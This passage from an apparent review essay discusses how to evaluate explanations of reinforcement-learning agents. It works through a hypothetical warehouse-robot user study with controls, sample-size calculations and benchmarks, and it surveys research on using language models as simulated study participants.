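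There is no direct evidence that XRL researchers avoid studies because of this incentive. Some publish disappointing results about their own work. For example, the reward forecasts in the goal identification study came from Towers's own thesis. Researchers may also run more studies than they report, and a survey of papers would miss the ones they left out.

### When a comprehension test matters less

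Some papers without participants don't need them. A surrogate tree can be used for formal verification, for example, in which software searches for any state where a policy would break a rule. The engineers could check whether the short warehouse tree ever sends the robot away from the charger when its battery has at most one move more than it needs to get there. The drop-off is 13 moves from the charger, and the tree sends the robot to charge whenever it has fewer than 16 moves left. If the robot never goes farther from the charger than the drop-off, the tree never breaks this rule, and the proof holds even if nobody finds the tree easy to read.

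However, the proof is about the tree, so it protects the robot only if the tree controls it. People also have to choose the right queries, and Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries to cover all risks is an open problem. Their experiment used 500 random queries per environment. With verification, people need to understand less of the policy but more of the rules, and participants in Siu and colleagues' study were poor at judging what formal rules allowed.

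Developers who build an explanation for their own use may not need to test it on other people. If it helps them find a programming error, as happened at NetEase, fixing that error is better evidence of the explanation's usefulness than a questionnaire. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for scientific discovery, where experts can check the proposed principle directly. Success in either case doesn't show that anyone else would understand the explanation.

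Doshi-Velez and Kim think evaluation without people can be appropriate when a method is immature or a user study would be unethical. But they consider proxy measures most suitable once user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the type of model being evaluated. It is doubtful whether XRL meets this condition, because the studies that Kohler and colleagues cite in favour of decision trees are mostly about classification.

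How much comprehensibility matters also depends on what an explanation is for. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao and colleagues asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience to rate 12 criteria from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and the crowd workers considered an investment assistant. The table gives the two groups' combined ratings, except for model improvement, which only experts rated.

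| Purpose | Comprehensibility (rank) | Faithfulness (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing what the AI can do | 4.24 (joint 1st) | 4.10 (4th) |
| Learning about the subject | 4.19 (3rd) | 4.24 (2nd) |
| Making a decision with the AI's help | 4.07 (4th) | 4.22 (3rd) |
| Improving the model | 3.94 (5th) | 4.61 (1st) |
| Adjusting how the AI behaves | 3.72 (8th) | 4.31 (3rd) |
| Auditing the model | 3.60 (7th) | 4.66 (1st) |

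Comprehensibility came sixth overall, while faithfulness, which corresponds to fidelity, came first. These results give some support to XRL researchers who test only fidelity and intend their explanations for debugging, but much less to those who say their explanations will help the public judge an agent or make decisions with it. The samples were small, none of the applications specifically involved reinforcement learning, and people's opinions about what they need may not match what helps them.

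The wording of the definition also matters. Liao and colleagues defined a comprehensible explanation as one that is easy to understand, for example because it is intuitive or takes little time. One expert rated comprehensibility lower for adjusting an AI system because the user "has time to stop and think for a while". Having time is a reason to accept an explanation that takes effort, but not one that people misunderstand. A safety auditor may be willing to spend an afternoon studying the robot's decision tree, but still has to reach the right conclusion about when the robot will turn back.

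## What a convincing study would have to show

No XRL study described so far combines a suitable audience, a faithful explanation, a test with correct answers and enough controls to show what caused a good score. But such a study is feasible, and the warehouse robot is a simple enough example to show what it would involve.

### The audience, its task and the explanation

The paper *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* recommends that researchers state what an explanation is for before choosing how to evaluate it. In the warehouse, the audience is the workers who share the aisle with the robot. When the robot drives away from its parcel's destination, they have to decide whether to leave it alone or press its stop button. The engineers want to put up a card that explains why the robot turns away.

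Their first idea is the short decision tree, which sends the robot to the charger when it has fewer than 16 moves left. Before recruiting anyone, they compare the tree with the robot in both normal and difficult states. When the robot is 8 moves from the drop-off with 18 moves left, it turns back because delivering the parcel and then reaching the charger would take 21 moves, but the tree would send it on to the drop-off. When the robot is one move from the drop-off with 15 moves left, it delivers the parcel, but the tree would send it to the charger. In both cases, a worker who had learned the tree perfectly would think that a working robot was broken.

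The engineers therefore write a new rule: "With a parcel on board, the robot goes to the drop-off only if its battery will last until it is back at the charger. Otherwise, it charges first." They run the robot from several hundred states and find that the rule predicts its move in nearly all of them. That is enough for the workers, who only need to know what the robot will do, although it doesn't prove that the neural network computes the length of the trip. An engineer who wanted to repair the network would need stronger evidence that the rule reflects how the network decides.

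Fidelity also affects how researchers should mark the test. Suppose the engineers had kept the tree, and it matched the robot in only 60% of the test states because most of them were close cases. Readers who followed the tree correctly 90% of the time would predict the robot's move in about 58% of cases. If researchers marked the answers only against the robot, they would conclude that readers had hardly understood the tree. Marking the answers against the tree as well would show that readers had understood it but learned something false about the robot.

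### Two tests and some ratings

Each participant studies the card for a few minutes. The card is then taken away, and the participant sees ten pictures of the aisle, each showing the robot with a parcel, its battery reading and its position. For each picture, the participant predicts whether the robot will move west or east, and the engineers find the right answer by running the robot from that state.

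The right answer is west in half of the pictures, and most of the pictures show close cases. With 18 moves left, for example, the robot goes east if it is 2 moves from the drop-off, because the full trip takes 15 moves. If it is 8 moves away, it goes west. Knowing only that a robot with a low battery goes to charge doesn't help people tell these two cases apart.

Results from ten pictures might not hold for others, so the researchers draw each participant's ten from a pool of 40. Towers, Du and colleagues similarly spread their questions evenly over 80 combinations of game screen and goal. They also noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly. Such moves can make a good explanation look bad, so reporting how often the agent departs from the behaviour described helps.

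A prediction test isn't enough by itself. Liao and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues which found that such tests only weakly predict success in real tasks. Participants therefore also watch ten clips in which the robot turns away from the drop-off. In five of them, it turns back despite having plenty of charge, because of a fault the engineers planted. Participants choose whether to leave the robot alone or press the stop button. After both tests, but before learning their scores, they rate how well they understand the robot and how much effort the task took.

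How participants are paid can affect how hard they try. In a pilot, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for chess puzzles solved without a mistake, and found that people took less care with a puzzle after making a mistake. They switched to deducting a fifth of the puzzle's bonus for each mistake. In the warehouse study, a small payment for each correct answer would avoid the problem.

### Fixing the criterion in advance

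Before collecting data, the researchers publish their main measure, their comparisons, their rules for excluding participants and the smallest gain they would consider useful. Otherwise, they could pick whichever result looked best. If they made ten independent comparisons and the card had no effect on any of them, they would still have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level.

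The main measure here is the share of correct predictions, and the smallest useful gain is 10 percentage points. If a pilot shows that people without the card get 50% right, a rise to 60% is modest. Readers would reach 60% by knowing only 20% of the answers and guessing half of the rest correctly. That gain may justify the price of a printed card, but a safety auditor would need to know far more, so a study of auditors should have a stricter criterion.

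### Controls and the errors they rule out

The researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. One reads the card and the other three are controls.

| Control | What the researchers do | Error it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Give one group only the instructions and the tests | Crediting the card with what people could work out by common sense |
| Placebo | Give one group a card of similar length that says the robot always picks the move that is best for its work | Crediting the rule with the effect of having something to read |
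| Plain video | Show one group unselected recordings of the robot for as long as others spend reading | Crediting the rule with what people could learn by watching |
| Unseen states | Test everyone on states that appeared in no example or recording | Mistaking memory for understanding |
| Leak check | Ask a few extra people to answer with the explanation in view but the picture hidden | Mistaking copying for understanding |

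Shymanski and colleagues consider a group given no explanation a flawed baseline, and propose placebic explanations instead. Including both baselines is safer. In their chess experiment, the placebo group did slightly worse on the test than the group without an explanation, although the difference could be due to chance. If a placebo distracts people, an explanation could beat it merely by being less distracting. The screens should also look the same in every group, to avoid repeating the blurring that may have annoyed the chess players.

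The plain video is probably the hardest control to beat. Videos of the agent produced the best results in the goal identification study, and it is unclear how much the method of selecting them contributed. If people learn as much from ordinary recordings as from the card, the engineers could show recordings on a screen instead and would not need to find a faithful rule.

In the leak check, people who can't see the picture should answer correctly about half the time. They would do much better if the sentence "The robot is going to the charger" stayed on screen during the test. The new rule passes because readers can't get a direction from it without applying it to a particular state.

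Researchers also need to be careful about whom they exclude. Towers and colleagues removed people who failed both questions about the survey's instructions, and also asked a comprehension question about each explanation. A check on the instructions is fair if everyone takes it before being assigned to a group. Removing people who fail a question about the card itself would leave only those who understood it and make the card look better than it is.

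### The number of participants

The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every answer were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.55. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 390 answers per group.

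Because one person's ten answers are not independent, the number of answers has to increase by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 741 answers, or about 74 people.

| Questions per person | People per group if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
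|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 | 127 | 185 |
| 10 | 39 | 74 | 144 |
| 20 | 20 | 57 | 131 |

Asking each participant more questions helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, each group would need at least 39 people even if each person answered hundreds of questions.

The assumed correlation of 0.1 is plausible. The video scores in the goal identification study imply a correlation of about 0.12, which would raise the requirement from 74 to 81. This calculation is possible only because Towers and colleagues published how many people got each number of answers right. More researchers should do the same, since an average alone isn't enough to plan the next study.

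If the card's true gain is 10 points over every control, a study with 74 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over any one control, but only about a 61% chance of detecting it over all three. Raising that to 80% takes about 103 people per group, or roughly 410 in total. At the £5 each that Towers and colleagues paid, this would cost about £2,050 before fees, though warehouse workers may be harder to recruit than the general public. The researchers can keep the 5% significance level for each comparison because the card has to beat all three controls.

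### What a null result would mean

Suppose the card's readers do not score significantly better than one of the control groups. With 103 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points. If the readers scored 2 points higher, the 95% confidence interval would run from −4 to 8, so the researchers could rule out the 10-point gain they were looking for. If the readers scored 5 points higher, the interval would run from −1 to 11, so the study would be inconclusive. Neither result would show that the card had no effect. Detecting a gain of 5 points over a single control would take nearly 300 people per group.

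The test might also be at fault. If engineers who know the robot well can't score close to 100%, the pictures are probably unclear. If people without an explanation already score 90%, an explanation can hardly raise the score. The researchers could give the card back to participants at the end and ask a few more questions. People who do well with the card in view but badly without it can follow the rule but don't remember it, so a card that stays on the wall may be enough for them.

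A clear null result would still apply only to this card, this audience and a few minutes of reading. A technician who studied the same rule for an hour might learn a lot from it.

### Separate results for understanding, preference and action

The card counts as comprehensible if its readers make more correct predictions than each of the three control groups. If they predict badly but rate their own understanding highly, the card has given them false confidence, and their ratings can't make up for failing the test.

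Measuring preferability requires giving people a choice between real alternatives. Liao and colleagues criticise studies that ask which explanation is "better" without saying for what. After the main tests, the researchers could show the card and the video, in random order, to the two groups that have seen neither, and ask which they would want in the aisle when deciding whether the robot needs help. The two groups total about 206 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. The card succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the share of people who choose it lies above 50%.

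To show actionability, a study must find that the card's readers make more correct decisions about the stop button than the control groups do. The researchers should report faulty and healthy robots separately. Suppose people without the card stop 60% of both kinds, so half their decisions are correct. If the card's readers stop 30% of both kinds, their behaviour has changed, but they are still right only half the time. If they stop 70% of the faulty robots and 30% of the healthy ones, they are right 70% of the time.

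The three results may well conflict.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions improve but decisions don't | Workers understand the rule but don't use it, or they already made good decisions | Check how well the control groups decided |
| Decisions improve but predictions don't | Workers learned something simpler, such as that a robot with plenty of charge shouldn't turn back | Try clips with less obvious faults |
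| Both improve but workers choose the video | The card is useful but unappealing | Redesign the card, or show both |
| Workers choose the card but neither score improves | Workers like the card but have not learned from it | Don't present it as an aid to understanding |

The most important result depends on the audience, so the researchers should also choose it in advance. For workers with a stop button, it is the decisions they make. For an auditor who has to approve the robot, it is how well the auditor can predict what the robot will do. For people who are free to ignore the explanation, it is their preference.

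### Shared tests

Even a good study of one card wouldn't show whether that card is better than explanations other researchers have tested on other agents. Milani and colleagues propose two types of benchmark for such comparisons. In a type-based benchmark, all entries have the same form, such as decision trees, and researchers score them in the same environments. Some of these environments should be simple enough for a tree to represent the best policy, so researchers can check whether a method finds it. In an objective-based benchmark, researchers compare explanations of any form on one task. The scores can include comprehensibility and how well users predict the agent.

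A type-based benchmark would help an engineer choose between two ways of building a tree. The warehouse study is closer to an objective-based benchmark, because it could compare the card, a tree and a video. An objective-based benchmark is more useful for deciding what to show workers, who have no reason to care what form an explanation takes. But its organisers would need to keep some test states secret, or developers could write explanations that cover only the questions in the test.

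Gyevnar and Towers warn that, without standard benchmarks, researchers can't compare their results even if they all use objective measures. Three studies that Towers and colleagues discuss illustrate the problem. All three used agents trained on different rewards, but participants named the agent's goal in one, chose the better of two agents in another, and picked the rewards that most influenced an agent in the third. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest a competition in an environment close to real use, which could draw attention to the field as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did for reinforcement learning.

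Towers and colleagues have since provided much of what a shared test needs. They published their trained agents, explanation methods and anonymised survey answers, so other researchers could test a new explanation on the same goals and add the control group the study lacked, which would see no explanation. But *BXRL*, a March 2026 proposal for explaining measurable patterns in an agent's behaviour, still repeated Gyevnar and Towers's call for objective measures and rigorous user studies more than a year after they made it. According to *BXRL*, the journal version of Milani and colleagues' survey found that XRL researchers evaluated comprehensibility and preferability less often than any other qualities.

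### Language models as participants

Some researchers have tried replacing participants with language models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven models repeat an experiment in which people rated explanations, predicted the decisions of an AI system and said how confident they were. The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical results. The models did best on the predictions and worst on confidence, so they would be a poor way to test whether an explanation makes people overconfident.

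In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models against five earlier studies with people, none of which involved an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The average rank correlation between the models' ordering of the explanations and people's ordering was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three items is exactly right one time in six. In those three studies, the models matched the human order in 18 of 42 cases, where chance would give 7. However, the 42 cases involve only three human orders, and these are uncertain. In one study, people's average scores were 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, but Kenny and colleagues treated that order as fixed. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 mini had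 an overall correlation of 0.88, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both had 0.71.

Kenny and colleagues point out that a model can misjudge every score and still get the order right if its errors are similar. Suppose people score 60% with the robot's card and 50% with the placebo, and a model scores 95% and 88%. The model is wrong by 35 and 38 points but still ranks the card first. However, its scores show a gain of only 7 points, and the engineers need to know whether the gain is at least 10. A strong model might also work out the robot's behaviour from the pictures alone and score close to 100% in every group. Kenny and colleagues had this problem in a text-classification task, where the models did well without any help.

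The evidence on the size of effects is worse. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models with people who had to decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up themselves. In a test that balanced the order of the options, the most accurate model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat with people would be off by about 3.5. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better. The experiment also measured reliance on answers, not understanding of explanations.

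Simulated answers also depend on the wording of the prompt, the persona given to the model, the order of the options and the format of the answer, according to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026). Researchers could change any of these until the results favoured the card, which is another reason to fix the method in advance.

Most of this work recommends a supporting role for language models. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to test whether explanations help predict a classifier's output, and presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers generate 50 simulated participants and read their reasoning to see whether they interpret a question as intended. The warehouse researchers could use the same approach to find unclear instructions before paying participants. A language model would also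 suit the leak check, because if a strong model can't do better than guessing when shown the card without the picture, people probably can't either.
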